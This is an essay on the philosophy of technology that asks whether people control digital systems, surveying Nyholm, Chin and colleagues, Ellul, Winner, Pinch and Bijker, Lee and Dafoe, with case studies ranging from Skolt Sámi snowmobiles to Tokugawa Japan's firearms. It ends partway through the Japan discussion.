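# Can digital systems be controlled by their designers and users? Arguments from the philosophy of technology

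## What it means to control a technology

Philosophy of technology studies what technology is, how people design and use it, and how it changes the societies that depend on it. Philosophers in the field have long disagreed about whether people control the technologies they make or whether technologies, once they exist, push people along a path that nobody chose.

The dispute is older than the computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, Francis Bacon and other early modern writers believed technology would help people flourish, and this confidence lasted until long after the Industrial Revolution had begun. The entry treats Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) as the turning point. The novel describes a country that bans machines for fear that they will improve until they replace humankind. The worry reached digital systems (computers, their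 software and the networks that join them) almost as soon as they existed. In 1950 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, saw a paradox in these systems. Pedersen and Brincker (2021) restate it in *Philosophy and Digitization*: people extend their powers by building systems that control things through information, but this exposes them to control by the same systems. Wiener also expected people to use the systems to control one another. A year later the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would at some stage take control. The philosopher Nyholm (2022) notes in *A new control problem?* that Turing made this prediction before anyone had coined the term "artificial intelligence".

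Whether such fears are justified depends partly on what control is, and the literature is often vague about that. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss the loss of control over AI at length seldom define control first.

### The instrumental view

Most people think of technologies as tools. The instrumental view develops this assumption into a theory, on which technologies are neutral means whose effects depend on the ends people choose. Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, calls this view a spontaneous product of modern civilisation and illustrates it with the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. On this view, a bank robber and a police officer can use the same gun, and the difference between robbery and law enforcement lies wholly in the person using it.

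The view makes control look easy because it gives each party a clear job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the corresponding engineering design process, in which engineers translate a client's need into functional requirements, which state what the device must be able to do, then into specifications for its crucial components, and finally into a blueprint. The client or society sets the ends, the engineers find the best means, and the user decides what to do with the result. If harm follows, somebody chose a bad end or used a good device badly, and the remedy is to choose or use better. The scheme has no proper place for harms that nobody chose. Feenberg observed in the preface to *Critical Theory of Technology* that if technology is neutral, even its immense social and environmental impacts are accidental side effects of progress, and people can only argue over whether the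 benefits outweigh them.

The scheme oversimplifies engineering. Only a minority of design tasks begin with a customer who wants a particular artefact, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Engineers set many tasks themselves, often because they notice something to improve in an existing product.

Philosophers have mostly argued against the claim that technology is neutral. Joseph Pitt defends it, arguing that technological products are dead matter and contain nothing that could bear a value. The majority reply that designers work towards goals, so an artefact suits some uses and makes others difficult or ineffective. The majority have the stronger argument, but it matters less to the question of control than it may seem to. A bread knife is far better for slicing than for hammering, yet the cook still has full control of it.

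Feenberg's lecture separates two questions: whether technology carries values, and whether people can direct its development. Instrumentalists think that technology is neutral and that people can direct it. Determinists agree that it is neutral but think its development follows its own laws. Those Feenberg calls substantivists think technology brings a whole way of life with it, and most of them also think its development follows its own laws. Critical theorists of technology, including Feenberg, agree that it carries values but think people can choose between alternative designs. Whether technology carries values therefore does not settle whether people can control it.

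His example of what can go wrong is Japan after 1868. The Meiji government imported Western technology, firmly believing that it would strengthen the state and leave traditional values alone. The technology soon appeared to be undermining the values it was supposed to serve, though how much of the older Japan survived is still disputed. A government in that position may fail to achieve its larger purpose in importing machines even if each machine does exactly what the government wanted it to do.

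### Control over a thing

Nyholm first distinguishes between direct and indirect control. The driver of an ordinary car controls its direction directly, by turning the wheel. A passenger with a willing and able chauffeur also controls where the car goes, but indirectly, by telling the chauffeur. The distinction also applies to people's control over themselves. Most people can raise an arm just by deciding to. Nobody can will a bad mood away, but someone who knows that jazz or a run in the forest usually helps can get rid of it that way. Much of people's control over software is also indirect, because a programmer writes instructions that a machine carries out later, in situations she will never see.

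Control can also be more or less robust, depending on the range of circumstances in which it holds. A skilled driver keeps control of the car in bad weather and when tired, while a less skilled driver may manage well on a dry morning but lose control in the first snow. An onlooker could not tell the two drivers apart on the dry morning, and people who test machines face the same practical difficulty. Nyholm notes that people may have an AI system under control in the laboratory but find it much harder to control outside.

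Finally, control has several dimensions. Nyholm names five and leaves room for more:

- whether the thing fits one's values, wishes or instructions;
- whether one understands it, and in how much detail;
- whether one can monitor it;
- whether one can intervene, how precisely, and how often;
- whether one can change it or stop it altogether.

The passenger with the chauffeur does well on some of these dimensions and badly on others. The car goes where she wants, she can watch the road, and she can have the car stop. But she may know nothing about engines, and she can intervene only coarsely, by asking for a left turn, for example, without being able to choose the angle of the wheel. A person with maximal control would have every dimension in full, over the widest range of circumstances. Nyholm thinks that people more typically have parts of this control, and that different people often have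 different parts.

This account is useful for identifying where someone's control is weak. It is less useful for comparing how much control people have, because Nyholm gives no rule for weighing one dimension against another. For example, it can't be used to determine whether a mechanic who understands a car but isn't allowed to drive it has more control than a driver who doesn't know how the car works.

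### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues start from what people want control for. They remark that a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will stay hungry, despite having power over the field. They therefore define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion and to "reliably achieve those goals". They use "goal" to mean a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires.

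Each qualification rules something out. Nobody can control travelling faster than light, because it is impossible. Nobody who plays the lottery fairly can control winning it, because they could win but not reliably. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does.

They call whoever sets the goals an "entity". It can be a person, a company, a government or a loose community of researchers, and they allow that an AI system could qualify if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. They call whatever the entity uses to reach its goals a "system". The two can overlap. A teacher, for example, sets goals for a class, and her own manner and beliefs are part of the means of reaching them.

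An entity must meet four conditions to be in control. It must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail or lose their purpose, as a job-seeker does when she gives up on one kind of job and applies for another. Its system must contain a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, determines whether the room is too cold, switches on the heating and reads the temperature again. The system must also have requisite variety, which is a range of responses wide enough to counter the disturbances it meets. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard will fail however accurate its thermostat is. Finally, if parts of the system have their own goals, those goals must fit well enough with the goals of the whole. A delivery company needs drivers who want to reach their stops on time, and it may offer a bonus to make sure they do. A driver's unrelated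 goals, such as learning the guitar after work, make no difference to the company.

Chin and colleagues also express the idea in symbols. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" if *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise. An entity is in control of a goal *g* if some system *s* is available to it for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". It is in control without qualification if it chooses only goals and systems for which the answer is "yes". It may still miss a goal occasionally, because reliable systems sometimes fail. Under this definition, an entity can be in control of one goal but not another, even when the other is a step towards the first. For example, the delivery company can make sure that parcels arrive on time without deciding how a driver takes each corner.

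Some social theorists deny that control in this sense exists outside engineering. Chin and colleagues discuss two of them, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that nobody can command a political system or a public debate from outside. In their view, an outsider can only perturb it, and should study how it works and shape the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues answer that a person who does this and reliably gets what she wanted is in control, if imperfectly. That seems right, but it depends heavily on what "reliably" means, and they deliberately leave both "reliably" and "plausibly" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. Someone who lowers her goals until she meets them all would then seem to be in perfect control. Chin and colleagues see the danger, since they count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a way of losing control, but their definition gives no way to tell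 the two kinds of goal apart.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Nyholm is concerned with control *over* something, such as a car, a mood or a robot. Chin and colleagues cite his article but distinguish their aim from his. They argue that people can keep control of what they care about without having direct control over AI systems. They compare this to a shepherd with a dog, who moves the flock where he wants it without controlling each sheep at every moment.

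The reverse can happen too. One of their examples of lost control is research journals swamped with fake submissions written by AI. Every sender may have excellent control over his chatbot by Nyholm's measures, since it writes what he asked for and he can read the text, correct it or close the window. The editors never touched the chatbot, but they can no longer give each paper a proper reading. They have lost control of a goal that matters to them, even though no machine has gained control of anything.

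This disagreement affects every argument that technology is out of control. Suppose someone proves that nobody can fully understand or steer a certain machine. On Nyholm's account, it follows that people lack some control. For Chin and colleagues, this follows only if people need to understand or steer the machine to get what they want. Passengers in a self-driving car plainly do, but a hospital that could switch to another supplier or go back to paper may not.

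The two accounts can still be combined. Control over a technology is the ability to set attainable goals for it and reliably achieve them. The idea of setting and achieving goals comes from Chin and colleagues, while "for it" restores the object of control from Nyholm's account. Nyholm's dimensions then show how much of this ability someone has and where it falls short.

### Who controls, and what they control

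Nyholm recommends asking, of any case of control, who is controlling whom or what. A digital system may be controlled by its designer, its user, the firm that owns and runs it, or a society acting through its laws and institutions. They may control an artefact's behaviour, its effects, or the course of technology as a whole. A motorist controls her car's behaviour, but she has much less control over its effects, because she cannot prevent the traffic jam that she and a thousand others create together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the consequences of technological decisions typically emerge only at the level of a whole society, where it is almost impossible to trace them back to a particular decision. For Feenberg, controlling the course of technology would mean that people could determine the next step in its development in accordance with their intentions, which skill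 in operating a device does not enable anyone to do.

A Netflix viewer has direct control over what plays, since she can start or pause a film. She has only indirect control over what the app offers her, through the ratings she gives and the programmes she watches. Pedersen and Brincker summarise an article by Brincker on this side of the service, which covers a change in how users give feedback and receive recommendations, as well as the personalised pictures that advertise each programme. By Nyholm's measures, the viewer's control is strong in some respects and weak in others. The offers may fit her wishes very well, and she can cancel her subscription. But she has little idea why she sees one picture and not another, and she cannot tell from her own screen what her neighbour sees.

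Brincker's complaint is that personalisation undermines a goal people have besides finding a film, which is to keep in touch with a culture they share with others. A viewer who mistakes a personalised page for the one everyone sees can no longer use it for this. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, the viewer is in control of the goal of an evening's entertainment but has lost control of the goal of knowing what other people are watching, and cancelling the service would not restore it.

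Netflix, unlike any viewer, can intervene and change the app. It can redesign the page for everyone, and Brincker argues that platforms could build interfaces that show what is shared and what has been personalised for the user. Netflix has less control over the effects, because a shared culture also depends on many other companies and on how millions of people spend their evenings. Neither Netflix nor its viewers can decide alone whether entertainment in general becomes personalised, and determinists doubt that anyone decides it.

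## Whether technology follows a course of its own

The French historian and sociologist Jacques Ellul (1964) took an uncompromising determinist position in *The Technological Society*. He called it vanity to pretend that anyone could check or guide the technical world then taking shape. The book, first published in French in 1954, is about technique, Ellul's word for all methods that people choose for their efficiency, so its argument does not depend on computers or any other particular machine. Techniques in this sense include assembly lines, propaganda campaigns, systems of vocational guidance and training plans for athletes.

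### Ellul's argument

The argument starts from the claim that people come to judge methods in every field by efficiency, or how much they get for a given effort. Ellul believed that technology still had clear aims around 1800, but that people then stopped discussing them and put their energy into the means. He thought that by his own time even comfort and hygiene no longer worked as aims, and he pointed to the scientists at Los Alamos, who lived in isolation in the desert because their experiments were so dangerous.

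When efficiency is the only standard, an engineer who compares two methods measures both and adopts the more efficient one. Ellul argued that this is not a choice, because the engineer merely records a result, which a machine could also do.

Techniques also lead to further techniques. The internal combustion engine made both the car and the submarine possible, and an advance in one field is usually useful in several others. Ellul concluded that the number of techniques grows geometrically and that each advance depends mainly on earlier techniques. Some techniques also work badly alone. In another of his examples, separate electricity networks are so costly and awkward to run that engineers will all want to connect them.

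Finally, Ellul argues that no standard from outside technique, such as a moral ideal, still has the force to hold this growth in check. He considered the proposal to give technology a new purpose, and predicted that technicians would want one precise enough to regulate machines. They would therefore calculate it from measurements of constant human needs. They would exclude moral judgement, because it is subjective and varies from one system of ethics to another, along with anything else in human life that cannot be treated mathematically. The new purpose would then be a product of the technique it was meant to govern.

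Ellul claimed less than his rhetoric suggests. He granted that particular techniques run into barriers, and his theory allows for governments that promote one line of research and hold back another. His claim was about all techniques taken together, and at that level he thought individual decisions make no difference. He also warned his American readers that events would follow the course he described only if people failed to assert themselves. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, says with some reason that dismissing him as a doomsayer is superficial.

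The argument's weak step is from efficiency to automatic choice. Nobody can measure efficiency before deciding what to count as a result. The timetable that carries the most passengers per train may not get them home soonest, and measurement cannot settle which of the two a railway should aim for. Ellul's own wording allows for this. He described a person who abandons a proven method after finding it less efficient from another point of view, and somebody has to choose that point of view. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on its last step, the claim that people can no longer effectively question what they count as a result. That claim is about how societies behave, and it may hold only in some cases.

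### Drift, imperatives and reverse adaptation

The American political theorist Langdon Winner thought that Ellul got several important facts wrong. Ellul treated science and technique as the same thing, for instance, and he described knowledge as growing by steady, logical addition, whereas historians had found conflict and abrupt changes of direction. But Winner also thought that the critics who listed such mistakes had avoided Ellul's conclusions. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he used the title phrase as a label for every claim that technology is out of human control, a complaint he had found in authors as different as the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the philosopher Martin Heidegger. He examined the claims separately and declined to say whether technology in general is out of control, because he thought the answer differed from claim to claim.

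Winner used the term "technological drift" for the build-up of unintended effects. People introduce many technologies, each for a narrow purpose, and the technologies interact in ways that no one anticipated. He introduced the idea with the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland who took up the snowmobile in the 1960s. The snowmobile made herding faster, as they had wanted. They could now do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter work that had kept them close to their animals, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the snowmobile chases strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and maintain the machines, and some sold their animals and left herding. Their highly egalitarian society became hierarchical very quickly.

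The herders bought their snowmobiles by choice and had control of the roundup, but they lost control of much of the way of life it belonged to, which nobody had chosen. Winner thought more than bad luck was behind such outcomes. In his view, industrial societies count on new technology to do more than its makers intend, because many of the surprises are welcome, and so they seldom take precautions against the unwelcome ones. He remarked that insisting on knowing in advance what the computer would mean for civilised life would have gone against normal practice. He called this pattern a "voluntary determinism".

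The technological imperative concerns what a technology needs in order to work. Winner wrote that "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". A car is useless without factories, repair shops, a fuel supply and roads, and each of these has requirements of its own. Some technologies require things that nobody had thought of as scarce, such as hearts, which Winner noted were not in short supply until surgeons could transplant them.

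The reasoning is that anyone who wants a result and has chosen a means to it must supply everything the means needs. Unlike the effects that make up drift, these requirements may be well known. People may even meet them before the technology arrives, as governments do when they rebuild their institutions to prepare for industry. In principle, people can escape the requirements by giving up the result or choosing another means, but Winner argues that they rarely see this as an option once they regard the result as a necessity. In a society that runs on electricity, people think they must have as many power stations as it takes, and they suspect anyone who disagrees of malice, stupidity or madness.

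Winner defined reverse adaptation as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". It can happen to a person who comes to value speed for its own sake and races through books that would have given her more to think about if she had read them slowly. It can also happen to a large organisation. After NASA achieved its goal of landing people on the moon, it had an enormous network of staff and equipment but no comparable task. To find a use for them, it proposed a space shuttle, a new aircraft system and expeditions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter. Winner observed that the underlying argument for each was that the country should not let the team break up.

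Winner described five patterns in the behaviour of large systems, which may look for a new mission, control their markets, influence the political bodies that regulate them, stimulate the demand they serve, or publicise threats and shortages that seem to justify their further growth. He gave examples of each but presented their growing importance as a hypothesis. He proposed, but did not carry out, a test that would compare how much of the US federal budget or of consumer spending follows these patterns with how much follows the traditional model, in which people first choose their ends and then find the means.

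### Three senses of determinism

The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished normative, nomological and unintended-consequences accounts of technological determinism, according to StudySmart's study notes *Other thoughts on Technological Determinism*. On normative accounts, technology is autonomous when a society lets efficiency and productivity override its political and ethical standards. Nomological accounts rely on laws of nature and treat technology itself as a cause of changes in social practice. Unintended-consequences accounts rest only on people's failure to foresee what their technologies will do.

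The nomological account is the most ambitious and has the least support. The historian Henry Adams thought he had found a law of acceleration in history, partly because the world's coal output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Winner argued that Adams should have looked instead at America's growing population, its new industrial cities and its shrinking western frontier.

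Simultaneous invention is better evidence that technology follows a course of its own. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray were both close to producing a telephone in 1876, and the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber found enough similar cases to conclude that a culture at a certain stage is bound to make certain inventions. But these cases show only that an invention does not depend on one inventor. How a society uses an invention still depends partly on the society. In antiquity, Hero of Alexandria built a primitive steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails, but the engine remained a toy and the cart was used only to wheel gods onto the stage.

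Ellul could accept this, since he was writing about modern societies, which take up inventions readily. Winner makes the dependence explicit in his reconstruction of Ellul's theory, where technical progress sustains itself if people everywhere are willing to seek out and use new techniques, if organised groups work on them in every field, and if there are existing techniques to combine. This willingness reflects what people value, and it can weaken. In 1974 and 1975 an international group of molecular biologists suspended part of their own research on DNA because it might endanger human life, although they soon decided that existing safeguards were adequate. Ellul's law of technical progress is therefore a normative account, even though he stated it like a law of nature. Reverse adaptation is normative too, since both describe societies that have stopped questioning their standards and could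 in principle start again.

Drift means that technologies have effects nobody planned. The evidence for it is strong, and hardly anyone denies it. But it does little to show that technology is special, because wars and tax reforms have unplanned effects too. Winner himself traced the observation back to the Athenian statesman Solon, who warned that there is danger in all action. Winner also thought that people could have foreseen and prevented many of the harms they call unintended, such as rising noise in cities, which suggests that they had some control and failed to use it.

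The technological imperative does not fit neatly into any of Bimber's categories. The necessity it describes is real, but it applies only to people who have chosen a goal and a means and are unwilling to give up either.

### Machines without wills

In *Utopia and Its Enemies*, the political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines will somehow develop wills of their own and turn their makers into servants. He attributed it entirely to a stale fear and hatred of machines. Ellul invited the objection by writing that technique "pursues its own course" and "tolerates no judgment from without". Winner defended such phrases on the ground that social scientists talk about society and bureaucracy in much the same way. A better defence is that none of Winner's claims requires a machine to have a will. The snowmobile changed the lives of the Skolt Sámi without having one. Kateb's objection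 is a fair criticism of Ellul's wording, but it does not refute Winner's claims.

Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military economy, raised an objection that is harder to answer. He wrote in *Pentagon Capitalism* that men "may be captives, but only of other men". He thought theories that treat people as captives of their weapons were self-defeating, because they draw attention away from the officials who make the decisions and make it harder to do anything about them. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, showed that this worry is justified when he cited runaway technology in his memoirs as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. The belief can also do harm when nobody is using it as an excuse. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point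 out that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has real consequences even if it is false.

Ellul's answer to Melman, as Winner reconstructs it, is that the people at the top do not control the course of technology either. They hold privileged positions, but anyone who replaced them would have to follow the same course. One way to decide between the two views is to ask whether different people in charge would have acted differently. NASA's search for a mission fits Melman's view fairly well, because particular officials asked for the money and particular politicians could have refused it. The case of the Skolt Sámi does not fit, because nobody held the herders captive and it is not clear that a change of leader would have kept the poorer families in herding.

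The physicist Robert Oppenheimer is an awkward case for both sides. He told a security hearing in 1954 that he had had doubts about developing the hydrogen bomb while the design made little technical sense. By 1951 the design had become so "technically sweet" that he felt the only question left was what to do with the bombs. He was one of the people Melman wanted to hold responsible, and he was free to object. But he did not object, because he treated the fact that the bomb could work as settling whether to make it, which is close to what Ellul would have predicted.

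### The bicycle

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, used the bicycle to develop an alternative to the view that each technique leads to the next by its own logic, in a straight line to the best design. Their central idea is interpretative flexibility, meaning that different social groups can see different things in the same artefact and so disagree about what is wrong with it. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of lecture notes on the case, the early riders of the high-wheeled bicycle were well-off young men who treated cycling as a sport and wanted speed. Women, whom custom had previously restricted to tricycles, put safety and stability first. The air-filled tyre also had more than one meaning, since it was a cure for vibration on low-wheeled machines and helped make cycling safer.

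Pinch and Bijker call the end of such disagreements closure. A design becomes stable when the relevant groups regard their problems with it as solved, and people then take its features for granted. Rosen reports in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* that this took nineteen years for the safety bicycle, which emerged with low wheels, a chain drive to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker consider women, elderly men and racing cyclists crucial to the outcome.

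The case challenges the weakest step in Ellul's argument. The groups wanted different things from a bicycle, so while they disagreed, no single design was the most efficient. Efficiency could not determine the choice of method until people had settled what a bicycle was for. In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, Brey concludes more generally from such studies that innovation does not run in a straight line from theory to application to the introduction of a technology.

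A defender of Ellul can reply that the bicycle is one technique and that his claim was about techniques as a whole. On this view, people would have gone on inventing and combining techniques at much the same rate whichever design had won. The reply is fair, but if the claim is compatible with any outcome for any particular device, we cannot infer from it whether people can control the devices they live with.

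A more serious limit of Pinch and Bijker's bicycle study is that, although it is good evidence against a fixed course for technology, it is much weaker evidence that people control technology. A design that could have turned out differently was not necessarily directed by anyone. Many groups pressed for solutions to their own problems, and such a process can produce a result that none of them controls. The groups also do not all have the same influence. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later assessment of Pinch and Bijker's approach, found that researchers had done only limited work on structural factors and proposed studying them with concepts from political economy and the sociology of organisations. These factors matter for control because a group that cannot get others to take its problem seriously has little say in the design.

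### Examinations marked by computer

Winner's account of reverse adaptation includes an early digital case, the College Entrance Examination Board's computer-scored mass tests for American school students. The tests could measure only what a student could express by marking squares in pencil on an answer sheet within four hours. Winner reported that it was not unusual for students in their last year of school to spend most of their time practising the kinds of tasks likely to come up. There was also concern that basic writing skills were declining because the multiple-choice tests did not measure them. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers as saying that if the board did not test writing, schools would not value it and teachers would not require it.

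This resembles what Winner described, since schools wanted educated students, a machine could score only part of what education consists of, and schools began to concentrate on that part. But it is reverse adaptation in the full sense only if teachers have come to think that good scores are what education is for. If a teacher still thinks writing matters and neglects it only because her students need the marks, her incentives have changed but her ends have not.

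Winner's evidence does not show which of these happened. The official's remark that schools would not "value" writing suggests that the schools' goals were at risk, but it is a second-hand prediction, and Winner gives no figures on writing skills or teachers' beliefs. The case is convincing evidence that a method of measurement can change what people do, but much weaker evidence that it changes what they want.

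The difference matters for control because teachers who neglect writing against their better judgement know what they are missing and will press for a different test. Teachers who have come to see the scores as the goal will be satisfied and, by their own standards, in control. Chin and colleagues' definition of control does not resolve this difficulty.

The official took for granted that the board could have tested writing, which also counts against the strongest reading of Ellul. Testing writing would have meant paying people to read essays, but nothing in the scoring technology prevented the board from deciding that this was worth the expense. An individual school was in a much worse position, because its students would have to sit the same test as everyone else whatever it taught them.

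## How competition can steer technology when nobody does

A school that disapproves of a multiple-choice examination can still devote more and more time to it. Suppose universities admit students by their rank in the examination, and every school would like to keep three hours a week for essay writing. One school gives up an hour of writing to practise test questions, and its students move up the ranking. The other schools see their own students slip and do the same. Once every school has done this, the ranking is roughly what it was before, but every student has lost an hour of writing a week. Each head teacher chose to change the timetable and may have foreseen the outcome. Yet none of them wanted it, and none can undo it alone, because a school that restored the hour would push its own students down the ranking.

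Competition can push people toward outcomes they do not want even if they foresee what their technologies will do and keep asking what efficiency is for. Winner's drift, by contrast, depends on a failure of foresight, and Ellul's argument depends on people having stopped asking that question. Competition can make people adapt, as the schools did, or eliminate those who refuse. The engineer Edward Lee and the political scientist Allan Dafoe have both built theories of technology on this kind of selection, with Lee applying it to products and Dafoe to whole societies.

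### Engineers as a source of variation

Lee, who teaches at Berkeley, coined the term "digital creationism" for the belief that every aspect of a technology results from someone's deliberate decision. He admits in *Are We Losing Control?* that he held this belief for most of his 40 years as an engineer. He now thinks technology develops much as species do.

Evolution by natural selection requires variation, inheritance and selection. In Lee's account, engineers supply the variation by writing new programs and altering old ones. Programs inherit much from earlier software because engineers work with existing programming languages, editing tools and code libraries. Lee thinks these affect the result more than all the engineers' deliberate decisions do. The surrounding culture selects, as people take up some programs and ignore others. In Rorotoko's *The Coevolution*, a summary of his 2020 book,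 Lee adds that success depends less on technical excellence than on the ability to "go viral". The process also runs in a loop, as when Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook. He suggests that teenagers may have done more than software engineers to make Facebook what it is.

Lee says people aren't losing control of technology because they "never had control" of it. He still thinks they can nudge its development, and says gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker.

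The argument proves less than this answer claims. Lee compares his old belief to taking credit for a bag of groceries, which ignores the centuries of work behind the car, the farms and the shop. But a shopper who goes out for bread and brings it home has achieved her goal, even if she deserves little credit for the loaf. The supertanker comparison has the same problem, since a crew that can reliably bring the ship into port by gentle pushes controls it. Lee refutes the idea that engineers decide every detail of what they make, but neither Nyholm nor Chin and colleagues require that for control. He is more convincing about the course of technology as a whole. He likens steering it to driving a car while the map keeps changing, partly because of the driver's own turns, and such a driver cannot count on reaching the destination.

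Lee thinks privacy laws have done little to protect privacy because they are a product of digital creationism, with lawmakers assuming that changing how companies and engineers behave would be enough. The laws have produced small print and pop-ups that make people either accept inscrutable terms or leave, and people accept. Lee therefore wants the law to act on users and their culture as well, for instance by educating the public. His example is the game *Pokémon GO*, whose maker, Niantic, says it carries no advertising but takes money from businesses to place a Pokémon near their premises. He also warns that breaking up monopolies could make matters worse by speeding up the mutations.

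The pop-ups are poor evidence for this conclusion. They make sense only under a law that lets companies collect data if users agree. Lee describes a failure of regulation by consent, and we can learn little from it about other ways of regulating producers, such as banning the collection outright. He also gives no measurements of what privacy laws have achieved. His faith in education fits badly with his own observation that users give up their privacy even when the terms tell them what will happen to their data. The example of the schools suggests a better explanation. Someone who refuses the terms of a social network loses touch with the friends who accepted them, so she may accept too, however well informed she is.

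### What the canoes show

Lee illustrates selection with a 1908 remark by the French philosopher Alain about the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copy existing boats, but nobody copies a boat that sank on its first or second voyage, so Alain concluded that the sea itself fashions the boats. Lee quotes the remark from Rogers and Ehrlich (2008), *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, a study of Polynesian canoes whose result he does not discuss.

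Rogers and Ehrlich asked whether the parts of a canoe that matter for survival change at a different rate from its decoration. They used a 1930s survey of traditional canoes to record which of 134 design traits were present in each of ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji. They classed 96 traits as functional, such as the way builders attached an outrigger, and 38 as symbolic, such as carved figureheads. They calculated a distance for every pair of island groups, which is the number of traits found in only one of the two, divided by the number found in at least one. For example, if two groups have 40 traits between them and share 30, the distance is 10/40, or 0.25. Because one culture had settled the whole region some 2,500 to 3,000 years ago, they took larger distances as a sign of faster change.

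The distances were smaller for functional traits, which had therefore changed more slowly. To see whether chance could explain the difference, Rogers and Ehrlich reassigned the labels "functional" and "symbolic" at random 10,000 times, and only 56 of those trials gave a difference at least as large. They concluded that selection had probably eliminated harmful changes when these led to poor fishing, failed migrations or drowned crews. Simulations suggest that as many as half the people on some long voyages may have died.

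However, the same pattern would appear if builders had taken care to keep designs that worked. Rogers and Ehrlich acknowledge that the designs may have changed through improvements that people chose carefully. Shennan (2008), in a commentary published with the study, pointed out that a practice can also spread because people copy what most of their neighbours do, whatever its merits. A later article, *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples*, also finds it difficult to separate selection on the canoes from biases in what people learn from one another. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* makes the modest and probably correct claim that it is "entirely plausible" that voyagers with better boats survived more often.

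The study therefore gives Lee's view of software very little support. He needs evidence that the design came from the surroundings and that the builders supplied only variations, but the canoe data cannot show this. If the builders chose their changes carefully, they were designers in the ordinary sense.

Software also differs from canoes in how it is selected. Whether a canoe survives at sea doesn't depend on what anyone wants, but users and managers select software for their own purposes, and a company can try a new version and withdraw it if the results are bad. When a program goes viral, its spread resembles the copying that Shennan described more than a hull's survival in a storm. Lee may still be right that nobody directs the process as a whole, but he needs other evidence.

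### Competition between societies

Dafoe's theory of "military–economic adaptationism" is about what happens to people who decline a useful technology. He published it in 2015 and restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Dafoe argues that technology opens a door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". This is his reply to critics of determinism, who often say that technology only opens the door and does not force anyone to do anything.

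The mechanism starts when a new technology gives its users an economic or military advantage. Any group is free to ignore it, but once one group adopts it and grows richer or stronger, the others come under pressure to follow. Groups that still refuse gradually lose resources to those that have adopted it. Eventually, only societies that use the technology remain, whether or not anybody thinks life is better with it.

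Most societies adapt before they are defeated. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he borrows from a historian of aviation, who observed that engineers test wings in wind tunnels to avoid crashing a series of aeroplanes. Similarly, a government can imagine losing a war and reform its army first. This makes the theory hard to test, because a historian studying the reform closely will find officials who talk about national greatness, and can reasonably conclude that their ideology caused the reform. Dafoe concedes that this is a problem of method. The danger is that people using his theory will attribute every adoption of a useful technology to competition, including those that owe more to fashion or prestige.

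Dafoe limits the theory mainly to large scales. He imagines selection working in layers, with individual choices at the bottom, then culture, then economic and military competition, and then the natural environment. People can do as they like in a lower layer as long as the result survives in the layers above. He thinks this explains why scholars who study particular decisions tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find regular trends. The theory is thus compatible with Pinch and Bijker's history of the bicycle, because the height of a front wheel didn't affect military competition between countries.

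The mechanism also works only if the technology brings a real advantage and somebody can use that advantage against those who don't adopt the technology. Dafoe accepts that military competition is much weaker than it used to be, though he thinks it still shapes politics through fears about national security.

Dafoe takes one of his examples, Britain's electricity supply, from the historian Thomas Hughes. Local power stations arguably suited the country's idea of democracy and lasted until the extra cost became excessive and Britain adopted a national grid. Ellul had said that engineers would connect separate networks because keeping them separate is costly. On Dafoe's account, though, people can put up with a costly arrangement for a long time if nothing threatens them.

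Competition also makes it harder to steer technology deliberately. One proposal is to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, like inventing the seat belt before the car. Dafoe considers this very important and says the whole field of AI safety rests on it, but he doubts it is often feasible. Anyone who knows the next workable step in a technology can build a business on it, so workable steps that nobody is already taking are rare.

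### Japan and the gun

To test his mechanism, Dafoe looked for a society that had resisted apparent competitive pressure, and chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from the early seventeenth century until the 1860s. Japanese armies had adopted the matchlock gun within decades of its arrival in the 1540s, and by the 1590s about 30 per cent of their troops carried firearms. After the civil wars ended, gunmaking declined. The American writer Noel Perrin made the case famous in 1979 with his thesis, quoted in lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, that Japan "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon". Dafoe goes further, saying that the Japanese forgot how to make firearms.

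Historians have since found that this is an exaggeration. Production did fall. The shogunate put the gunsmiths of Nagahama under a magistrate and paid them a stipend whether they made guns or not. The gunsmiths of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only about 500 a year, or on another estimate fewer than 50, around 1700. Yet 150,000 to 200,000 guns probably remained in circulation throughout the period. Farmers used them to scare deer and boar away from crops, hunters held licences for them, and samurai turned marksmanship into a martial art with its own schools and secret scrolls. The Japanese still used guns, but they had largely stopped fighting with them and had done little to improve them.

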